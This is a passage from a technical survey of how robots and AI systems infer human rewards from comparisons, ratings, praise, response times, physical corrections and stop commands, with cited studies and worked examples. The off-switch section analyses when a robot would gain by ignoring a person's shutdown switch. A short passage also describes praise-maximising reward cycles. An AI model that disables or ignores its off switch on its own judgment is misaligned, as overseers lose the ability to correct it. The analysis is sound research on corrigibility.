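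This is the Boltzmann rule, and its rationality level, β, is the multiplier on the average-reward condition. For the three routes, an average shortfall ε of half a point gives β ≈ 0.83, and the person takes them 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the time. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. Choosing at random would lose one point on average here, so an ε of one point gives β = 0. A larger ε makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to pick worse options.

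Jaynes stressed that such estimates are justified whether or not experiments agree with them. A modeller who knows something about how people make mistakes should use that knowledge instead.

The link to psychology is also looser than it may look. Jeon and colleagues call their person a *satisficer*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, and conclude that satisficing is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality. But *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes Simon's satisficer as someone who searches for an option that meets an aspiration level and doesn't optimise. In the simplest version, a person who would accept any route worth −7 or better takes whichever of the first two routes comes to mind first, and never takes the third. Under the Boltzmann rule, the best route is always the most likely choice and the third always has some chance of being chosen. The equivalence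 seems to hold only when satisficing is defined by the average shortfall, which leaves out much of Simon's idea.

Others reach the same rule from different starting points. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a person who weighs expected reward against the effort of working out what to do. β is higher when thinking takes less effort, and when it takes none the person always picks the best option. An older justification is the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

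Luce's axiom predicts choices poorly when some of the options are near-duplicates, as routes often are. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an online study. One group chose between equally short routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. (A third route, through the obstacle, was there only to catch inattentive participants.) Another group of 37 had the same choice with two more routes added on the right, both very similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann rule counts each added route as a fully separate option, so it predicts that only 23% will go left, but 41% did.

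A robot that expects only 23% of people to go left will infer too strong a preference from a leftward choice. Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories surround it. Their version predicted 47.5%, which didn't differ significantly from the observed share, although 37 answers to one question are weak evidence. The people in this study came closer to treating the similar routes as one option. That fits poorly with maximum-entropy IRL, which gives three equally good roads a third each even when two of them share a first stretch, a property presented as an advantage of the method.

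*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions random-utility models, an alternative to the Boltzmann rule that is common in marketing research. These models assume that people always pick what seems best at the moment, but that how good each option seems varies at random. If the randomness follows one particular distribution, they reproduce the Boltzmann rule exactly. The paper also raises the more serious objection that people often err in systematic ways, which random noise cannot describe.

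### What has to come from outside

The formula says how to update once the choice set, the grounding and β are in place. It gives no help in finding them.

Implicit choice sets are the most obvious gap, because the robot sees what the person did but has to assume what else they could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because it is the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. The choice set matters even when nobody overlooks an option. Suppose the robot's owner demonstrates the route round the rug, and the robot knows of a third route, through the garden, worth −7 either way. The robot's belief that *w* = 2 then rises to 0.69, rather than the 0.73 it would reach with only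 two routes.

Researchers don't agree on the choice set even for familiar signals. For Jeon and colleagues, a correction is a pick from every push the person could have given. Larian and colleagues treat it as a comparison between the corrected trajectory and the robot's own, which Jeon and colleagues list as a separate signal called improvement. Demonstrations vary more:

- Jeon and colleagues compare the demonstration with every possible trajectory.
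- Larian and colleagues apply the rule one action at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir did.
- Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, pair each demonstration with random behaviour, which worked better in their experiments than pairing it with other mediocre behaviour.
- Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, compare it with whatever the machine has done so far in training, and add new behaviour as training goes on.

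The last two choices are mainly practical. Brown, Ek and Mullins point out that the set of all possible trajectories may be infinite, and that a sum over it is hard to handle when the reward is a neural network. They also object that a single choice can't express a ranking or a failed demonstration. They instead turn feedback into partial rankings and treat each item as a Boltzmann choice over everything below it. Failed demonstrations then rank below the robot's own behaviour. Their scheme doesn't cover pushes, language or the state of a room. It is also hard to believe that a person giving a demonstration is choosing between it and the robot's later mistakes, so the choice set serves more as a training device than as a description of the person.

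The grounding can matter just as much. In the rug example, pressing stop maps to standing still, so every candidate reward needs a value for standing still. The formula for routes, which subtracts length and rug cells, would have made standing still better than either route, so the example set its value separately at −7. If the value had been −1, because the groceries could wait, the stop would have raised the belief only from 0.73 to 0.76. If it had been −10, because there was ice cream in the bag, the stop would have raised the belief to 0.94. For an instruction, someone or something has to decide which trajectories count as avoiding the rug. For punishment, the robot needs the trajectory the person expected, which it may never see.

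Many projects simply pick a value for β, even though it determines how much the robot learns from each signal. Metz and colleagues set β to infinity in their baseline experiments with six kinds of simulated feedback, and test noisier feedback separately. An infinite β is reasonable for a simulated teacher programmed to be right, but much less so for a person who is tired or in a hurry. People may also be more reliable with one signal than with another, so a value that suits comparisons may not suit stops.

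Finally, multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known, so that one mistake or passing circumstance doesn't affect several of them. Suppose the owner picks the route round the rug on the screen, and a minute later presses stop, both because the rug is still wet from cleaning. The second signal adds almost nothing to the first, so the robot's estimate should stay near 0.73, even if it knows nothing about wet rugs, but multiplying the likelihoods raises it to 0.90.

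## Comparisons, ratings and praise

Comparisons have an obvious choice set and need no grounding, so the main thing left to choose is the human model. Most projects use the Boltzmann rule for two options. Statisticians call it the *Bradley–Terry model*, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ is

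$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2))}}$$

### From answers to a reward model

When the reward function is a neural network, developers usually look for the single network that makes the recorded answers most probable. They do this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid r) + \mu_2 \log P(\xi_2 \succ \xi_1 \mid r)\big]$$

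The sum runs over all the pairs. If the person chose $\xi_1$, then $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0, and if they chose $\xi_2$, the values are reversed. If they had no preference, both are one half.

With β = 1, a pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the chosen trajectory one point higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen one a point lower. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the network gave to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.73 when the network is wrong by a point and 0.007 when it is right by five, so most of the change in scores comes from pairs the network gets wrong.

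Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. This is harmless when ranking chat answers, but it matters when the network scores single steps and the task can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid where each step loses a point until the machine reaches a goal. A reward that adds a point for each step would fit comparisons between clips of equal length just as well, but a machine that maximises it will avoid the goal forever.

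An answer also doesn't show how much better the chosen option was. If many people judged the same pair, the share who chose each option would give some idea. But Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that large projects typically ask about each pair only once. The network can then learn the strength of a preference only from how the answers to different pairs fit together.

### Ratings and where people draw the lines

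Rating two trajectories lets a person report that both are bad, which choosing between them does not. It is less clear whether rating or comparing is easier. Metz and colleagues repeat the common assumption that comparing is easier, but *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which people found that rating took less effort.

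The simplest way to use ratings is to treat them as noisy measurements of the reward. Metz and colleagues train a network so that its rewards over a clip add up as closely as possible to the rating. This suits their simulated raters, who divide the range of rewards into ten equal bands, but human raters may well use unequal bands.

Baur and colleagues use an *ordered-logit model*, which allows for this. The rater forms an impression of the trajectory, equal to its reward plus random noise, and reports the band it falls into. The edges of the bands are *cutpoints*, written ψ. The probability of rating *k* out of *K* is

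$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(\xi)-\psi_k}} \;-\; \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(\xi)-\psi_{k-1}}}$$

with $\psi_0 = -\infty$ and $\psi_K = +\infty$. Suppose two people have the same reward function and watch the robot take a route worth 4 points, but one has stricter standards.

| Rater | Cutpoints | "Bad" | "Fair" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 and 3 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Strict | 2 and 5 | 12% | 61% | 27% |

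Raters can set different cutpoints between labels, so a "good" from one and a "fair" from another can reflect the same reward. The modeller has to estimate these cutpoints along with the reward. Raters may also move their cutpoints, and Kharyal and colleagues cite research on how people recalibrate their standards over time. Their method can start with fine distinctions among poor attempts and merge those classes once the machine improves.

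They also use only the order of the ratings. Their training procedure takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks the trajectories by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating. They prove that if raters make no mistakes, this keeps every reward function that puts higher-rated trajectories above lower-rated ones and rejects all others. An earlier method by White and colleagues (2024) pulls the predicted rewards of all trajectories in a class towards the middle of the class's band, which can exclude the true reward. In a study with human raters on two robot tasks, the new method did better than White's, despite large differences between participants.

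In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) use ratings as numbers as well as classes. They object that ordinary classification treats mistaking a 4 for a 3 as just as bad as mistaking it for a 1, so they add a squared-error term to White's method. The objection seems too strong for that method, which already gives a class less probability the further the predicted reward lies from its band. The combination beat White's method on six simulated tasks, but the ratings came from fixed reward thresholds, so the result is little evidence about whether the distances between human ratings are meaningful.

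### Praise depends on what came before

People who praise or punish a machine while it learns also change their standards as it improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. In the first two rounds, the bad dog cut across the green squares, the alright dog took a long way round and the good dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long way round. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

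Workers praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. For the first step of the third round, the average score was +9.8 from workers who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an alright one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage function*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

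Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action *a* and then following the current policy π, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following π throughout. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 1, 2 and 3. While the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = +1. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 3 = −1. The best action's own advantage, and with it the praise, falls to zero as the learner comes to take that action every time.

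The formula doesn't fit the experiment exactly. Workers with an alright dog saw no change in its behaviour, so the advantage was zero, but they still punished it. The results are better evidence for the general idea that feedback depends on past behaviour than for this equation.

If the learner's policy stayed fixed, a machine could safely maximise advantages as if they were rewards, because they differ from the true reward only by potential shaping. But the policy changes during training, so the trainer judges actions against different standards at different times. Real trainers are also inconsistent. If an owner praises the robot warmly for leaving the rug but scolds it only mildly for stepping back on, a robot that maximises praise will keep stepping on and off, which researchers call a *positive reward cycle*.

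Fading praise causes a different failure. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated it with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats feedback as an example of the reward for the latest action. They used many quick rewards to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. One reward was less than it had received before, so the algorithm lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still.

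Their own algorithm, COACH, makes any praised action more likely. It learned five behaviours on the same robot in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can still end up with poor behaviour, and proved that a modified version converges for three kinds of feedback. These algorithms learn a policy without inferring a reward function.

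To infer a reward from praise or punishment, the observer needs to know what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues account for this by mapping punishment to the expected behaviour. Suppose the robot takes the route round the rug, worth 5 points, and β is 1. An owner who expected the muddy crossing, worth 4, praises the robot with probability 73%. An owner who expected it to wipe its wheels and cross, worth 5.5, praises it with probability 38%. An observer who ignores these expectations will conclude that the second owner dislikes the detour. A chat user's thumbs-up may depend on expectations in the same way.

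### What people compare in a short clip

In many experiments, people compare short *segments* of trajectories, and the reward model is trained on the assumption that they prefer the segment with the higher total reward. This total leaves out the situations at the start and end of the segment. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because only the second includes damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

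They propose that people judge how far a segment departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this the segment's regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma \mid r) = \sum_{(s,a) \in \sigma} \big[V^*_r(s) - Q_r(s,a)\big]$$

Here σ is the segment, $V^*_r(s)$ is the best total reward available from state *s*, and $Q_r(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action *a* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the higher probability of being preferred to the segment with less regret, rather than the one with more reward.

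In the hall on a rainy day, the first metres towards the rug and towards the detour have the same reward, but their *Q*-values are 4 and 5. The model that compares summed rewards predicts that people will split evenly between clips of the two. The regrets are 1 and 0, so at β = 1 the regret model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the clip of the detour. The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task with no chance events, so the earlier comparisons of whole routes don't depend on which model is used.

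Knox and colleagues tested both models with online workers, who learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost a dollar or two per move. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After dropping workers who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 workers. Since they knew the game's rewards, they only had to fit the scale of each model.

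The regret model describes people better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicts single answers well. Their average losses were 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing, which means they gave the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 57% and 54%. Ties account for part of the remaining loss, since no model can score below 0.69 on them.

The difference mattered more when the researchers used the answers to learn a reward. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The larger set included a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected only to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

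The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is doubtful if they lack expertise or can't see everything that happened. It also requires a planning calculation for every candidate reward, which the researchers had to approximate.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Researchers still usually assume that people judge by summed reward. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), works out what a network learns if people answer by regret instead. Both models add up one number per step and put the difference between the two sums into the same formula, so the network learns whichever number people used. When people answer by regret, that number is the *optimal advantage*, $Q_r(s,a) - V^*_r(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. For the first metre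 in the hall, it is 0 towards the detour and −1 towards the rug, while the true reward is −1 either way.

Exact optimal advantages are safe to maximise in the environment where people gave their answers, again because they differ from the reward only by potential shaping. Machines even learn faster from them than from the reward, because the best action in each state is immediately clear. This may explain why reward models work as well as they do even though they rely on a poor model of people.

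However, advantages can fail when the environment changes. Suppose building work stretches the detour to eight metres. Under the true reward, crossing the rug is still worth 4 points, but going round is now worth only 2. If a robot has learned that steps along the detour lose nothing and applies this to the added metres, it will still go round.

Estimation errors can also cause bad behaviour. Comparisons don't fix the constant, so the best action may score slightly above or below zero. If some loop of moves has a positive total, a machine that maximises the total will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, it will end the task, even when it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared the total-maximising machine with one that picked the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the best loop's total correctly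 predicted which did better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward there, moved the scores closer to their correct values but didn't remove the problem.

This problem mostly doesn't affect chat assistants, because developers treat each reply as a complete task. Knox and colleagues point out that the scores from these assistants' reward models could equally well be advantages, and the training code would be the same. The distinction would matter if a developer wanted to add up the scores over a whole conversation.

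### Changing the person to fit the model

Regret and summed reward also differ when luck is involved. Suppose a safe action gives 0 points, and a gamble either wins *w* points or loses 10, with equal chances. A person who compares sums and never errs prefers the win to the safe action, and the safe action to the loss, for any positive *w*, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. That depends on whether *w* is above 10. If it is, a person who judges by regret would prefer the gamble to the safe action even when it loses, because gambling was the better decision.

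Knox and colleagues (2022) proved that, given unlimited answers, those based on regret always determine which policies are best, while those based on sums sometimes don't. They suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards each model in similar games. The table shows whether the answers moved significantly towards the intended model.

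| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each segment's sum or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing people the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all. The researchers attributed the failure in the third row to fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. For the last row, they replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

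Most of the changes improved the learned rewards, including some that hadn't significantly changed the answers. But teaching people to add up rewards in the same game made the learned rewards worse.

One worry is that this training changes people to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it changes only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible in their games, where the researchers supplied the goal as a list of points, but in practice nobody has such a list. A person who has learned to count only immediate outcomes may ignore the car heading for the wall when they would otherwise have noticed it. Untrained people in these experiments tended to judge by regret, so training them to use sums moves them away from how they naturally judge.

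"Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral either, because people must guess whether to judge the decision or the result. Rewording an ambiguous question is ordinary survey practice, and it seems much less worrying than teaching people a calculation. A stronger test would let participants bring their own goals and ask them afterwards whether the learned reward matched. The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since judgments of results can show that winning a lottery is good, while judgments of decisions can show that buying a ticket is unwise.

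### What response time adds

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take may supply the strength that a single answer lacks. The usual account is the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence builds up in the person's mind, drifting towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, with random noise on top. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold, +*a* for one option or −*a* for the other. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas for a reward difference *d*:

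$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ad}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a \tanh(ad)}{d}$$

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula with β equal to 2*a*, so a more cautious person, with a higher threshold, makes fewer mistakes. With *a* = 1, the model predicts:

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time (a tie takes 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
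| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

An observer who sees only choices has to rely on rare mistakes to distinguish a difference of 2 from one of 4. People make a mistake in about one in 55 answers when the difference is 2, and one in 3,000 when it is 4. The average response time is half as long for the larger difference. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error from also using response times grows much more slowly. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision-making, and notes that many old experiments have time stamps from which researchers could recover response times.

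Response times may also help a model adapt to a new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that adjusts to examples of someone's choices without retraining. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough when the person's reward is unlike those in training, and that adding response times solves this. The proof assumes the drift-diffusion model and several annotators who share the same reward.

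Real response times are messier, because they include reading time and some people are slower than others. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use only the order of the times, and compare them only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. With simulated times, their method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. With real times from a dataset of 227 crowdworkers judging chatbot answers, it did poorly. The workers also had to explain and categorise their choices, which may have hidden any link between time and strength of preference.

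Agreement between annotators worked better as a measure of preference strength on the same data. Each pair had four judgements, and using their level of agreement raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. But four judgements take more labour than one, and an even split may come from annotators with strong but opposing preferences.

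## Corrections, takeovers and stop commands

People usually give comparisons and ratings after watching a clip. Someone standing next to a working robot can also step in by pushing its arm, taking over the controls or pressing stop. They do this mainly to change what the robot is doing, but it is also evidence about what they want.

Robot designers have traditionally ignored that evidence. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way when a person pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. If the robot carries a mug too high above the table, the person has to keep pushing it down until it arrives. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue that people push because the robot has the wrong objective, so it should revise the objective and finish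 the task differently.

### From a push to new weights

To learn from a push, the robot has to guess which trajectory the person had in mind. Bajcsy and colleagues take the planned trajectory $\xi_R$ and bend it:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U$$

Here *U* is the force of the push at the moment of contact and zero at all other times, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix *A* links each point to its neighbours. Without these links, only the touched point would move, leaving a sharp spike.

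Suppose the plan has seven points, all 30 cm above the table, and a push lowers the fourth by 9 cm. If *A* penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring points, and the two ends stay in place, the result is:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned height (cm) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Height after the push (cm) | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 |

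Bajcsy and colleagues used a version of *A* based on acceleration, which gives a rounder curve.

The robot then compares the two trajectories. Write $f(\xi)$ for the list of feature totals along a trajectory and *w* for their weights, so that the reward is $w \cdot f(\xi)$. The update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big[f(\xi_H) - f(\xi_R)\big]$$

In the example, the heights add up to 2.10 metres before the push and 1.83 after it. With α = 1 and a starting weight of zero, the weight on height becomes −0.27. The robot loses reward for height, so it plans a lower path for the rest of the task. If it had just followed the bent path, it would have brought the mug back up to 30 cm.

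Bajcsy and colleagues derive the update by applying the Boltzmann rule to intended trajectories, subtracting from each one's reward a penalty for the effort of bending the path that far. They approximate the rule's denominator near the current plan, because it sums over every trajectory the person might have intended, which is too many to add up while someone is holding the arm. The log-probability of the push then becomes $w \cdot [f(\xi_H) - f(\xi_R)]$ minus the effort, which doesn't affect the update because it doesn't depend on *w*. With a bell-shaped prior around the initial weights, the most probable new weights are the ones in the formula.

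In this derivation, the learning rate α is the variance of the prior, so a robot that is less sure of its initial weights changes them more. The approximation also means that pushes shift the robot's belief without narrowing it, so the tenth push changes the weights as much as an equal first one. When nobody pushes, the two trajectories are identical and the weights don't change, so the robot learns nothing from being left alone.

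### Do people find it useful?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup. In one task the robot tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control.

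With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one. They also rated the robots on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

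The difference in predictability wasn't significant. One participant remarked that after a hard push the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The study gives good evidence that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, but ignoring them is a weak baseline. Each task had only one unknown weight, the researchers had already given the robot the right feature, and all the participants had technical backgrounds. Since the researchers also chose the goal, the results don't show whether the method recovers what people want for themselves.

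Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe the method at greater length in *Physical Interaction as Communication* and add a more demanding comparison. In simulation, they tested a robot that adopts each bent path as its new plan without updating any weights. This robot needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person than the robot that learned. In a flat world simple enough to allow it, they also compared the update with a fuller calculation that keeps probabilities for the candidate weights. The update did slightly worse, but the gap was small compared with the gap to impedance control.

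### When a push changes too much

It is hard to lower a robot's hand without also turning it. Suppose the push in the example tilts the cup by 4.5 degrees, a twentieth of a right angle, and the tilt spreads along the path in the same way as the change in height. Total tilt then rises by 0.15. If the robot started with a weight of −1 on tilt, the update raises it to −0.85, so the robot does less to keep the cup upright. The person then has to make another correction to undo this unintended change.

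Losey and colleagues propose assuming that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot scales the features to be comparable, finds the one that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. Here height changed by 0.27 and tilt by 0.15, so only the weight on height changes. A later push can still change the weight on tilt.

They first tried this on a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body. That person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when every weight changed at once, and 3.56 when one changed at a time. A study with 12 people gave mixed results. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one weight at a time led to better final weights. When only the height was wrong, it better preserved the weight on the cup's angle but left the robot with a significantly worse height. This is probably because,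 when a push meant to lower the cup changes its angle more than its height, the robot updates only the weight on the angle.

In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But it didn't significantly change how long or how hard they pushed or, overall, the regret of the path the robot actually took. The researchers had told participants how each version learned, which may have affected how they pushed.

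Both versions treat pushes as independent once the weights are known, but a person who lowers the arm and then straightens the cup may be making one correction in two steps. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) therefore evaluates the sequence as a whole, because corrections may be more informative together than separately. Preferences about timing are also not covered. Losey and colleagues note that if someone wants the arm to slow down, the robot would need a different way to infer the intended trajectory.

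### When the robot lacks the right feature

The update can only change weights on features the robot already has. If the robot has no feature for height, a downward push still changes other features, such as the distance to the laptop, and the robot will adjust their weights instead. Keeping probabilities for several reward functions doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among them even if none is right.

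Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot doubt the whole list. They treat the rationality level β as unknown and update a joint belief about β and the weights:

$$P(w, \beta \mid \text{push}) \propto P(\text{push} \mid w, \beta)\, P(w, \beta)$$

A high β fits best if some candidate explains the push well. If the push looks like a poor choice under every candidate, a low β fits best, and the robot learns little from the push.

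For example, suppose the robot considers only two things the person might care about, keeping the arm away from the laptop or keeping it away from themselves. It scores three possible pushes:

| Push | If they care about the laptop | If they care about their own space |
|---|---|---|
| Left, away from the laptop | 3 | 0 |
| Right, away from the person | 0 | 3 |
| Down, which also moves slightly away from the laptop | 1 | 0 |

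The person wants the mug lower and pushes down. A robot that starts with equal beliefs and assumes β = 1 puts the probability that the laptop is the reason at 72% after one push and 86% after a second. If the robot still starts with equal beliefs but treats β as equally likely to be 0 or 1, then after two pushes it puts the probability of the laptop at only 52% and the probability that β is 0 at 94%. This suggests that the robot should stop adjusting weights and perhaps ask.

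In this example, the caution slows learning when the person does care about the laptop. After one push to the left, the robot with the fixed β would be 95% sure of this, and the more cautious robot only 76%. More pushes that fit a candidate would raise the cautious robot's estimate of β and close the gap.

A low β can mean that a feature is missing or that the person is clumsy, and it doesn't identify the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues also point out the opposite risk, that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the features it has and treat the rest as noise. This becomes more likely as the list of features grows, because a long list nearly always contains something that fits a single push. The robot then needs more, and more varied, input to detect the mismatch.

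### Stop, or let it run

A stop command doesn't indicate a direction, so the robot can't use it to change its plan towards anything in particular. The simplest model, used in the earlier rug example, treats the stop as a choice between two trajectories, one where the robot freezes on the spot and one where it carries on with its plan. This assumes that the person knows the plan. If someone pressed stop because they wrongly thought the robot was heading for a vase, the robot would draw a conclusion about its actual route, which the person never had in mind.

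Jeon and colleagues got this model by extending the one-shot game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. That game also bears on whether a robot should leave its off switch working. Suppose the robot thinks its one possible action is equally likely to be worth 5 points or −3, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it acts regardless, it expects 1 point. If it waits for a person who knows the value and never errs, it expects 2.5, because the person blocks the action when it is worth −3. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 5, waiting would gain nothing. If the person chose wrongly 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.9, and the robot would do better by ignoring the switch. The robot's reason to defer therefore depends on its own uncertainty and on the person's judgement.

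### Stops that come after mistakes pile up

When someone presses stop is also informative, but the two-option model doesn't use this timing directly. Baur and colleagues model a supervisor whose patience runs out. They measure the robot's mistake at each step, $\Delta_r(s,a)$, by how far its action falls short of the best one available, as in the regret model of comparisons.

If nobody has pressed stop yet, the probability of a stop at step τ, called the *hazard*, is

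$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t}\, \Delta_r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

A larger λ means a stricter supervisor, and ρ, which is at most one, sets how slowly old mistakes fade. The probability that the first stop comes at step τ is the hazard at that step times the probability of no stop at any earlier step. If the recording ends without a stop, the robot multiplies the no-stop probabilities for all the steps.

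Suppose the robot rolls onto the rug at step 2, brushes against a vase at step 3 and does nothing wrong at steps 1 and 4. The robot loses one point for each mistake the owner cares about. Both λ and ρ are 0.5.

| What the owner minds | Stop at step 2 | Stop at step 3 | Stop at step 4 | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and vase | 39% | 32% | 9% | 20% |
| Vase only | 0% | 39% | 13% | 47% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

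A stop at step 2 shows that the owner minds the rug. A stop at step 3 leaves the robot unsure about the rug, since such a stop is fairly likely under both of the first two rows. If the owner lets the robot finish, the robot should lean towards "neither", although an owner who minds both would stay silent one time in five.

A weakness of this model is that it gives accidental stops zero probability, so one slip of the finger can rule out the true reward function. The model allows for some foresight, because *Q* includes future losses and a step towards the vase already counts as a mistake. But it can't describe someone who expects the robot to make a mistake and presses stop before it does.

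Baur and colleagues simulated all their stops with this same model, setting ρ to 0.1, so a mistake lost nine-tenths of its weight after one step. Their results therefore show what the robot can learn if people behave this way, but not whether they do. In a small grid world, stops gave strong evidence about which areas to avoid but little about where to go.

A stop doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, and it often leaves unclear which of several recent actions was the problem. It also ends the attempt, so the person never reacts to the rest of the plan.

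### Taking over, and choosing not to

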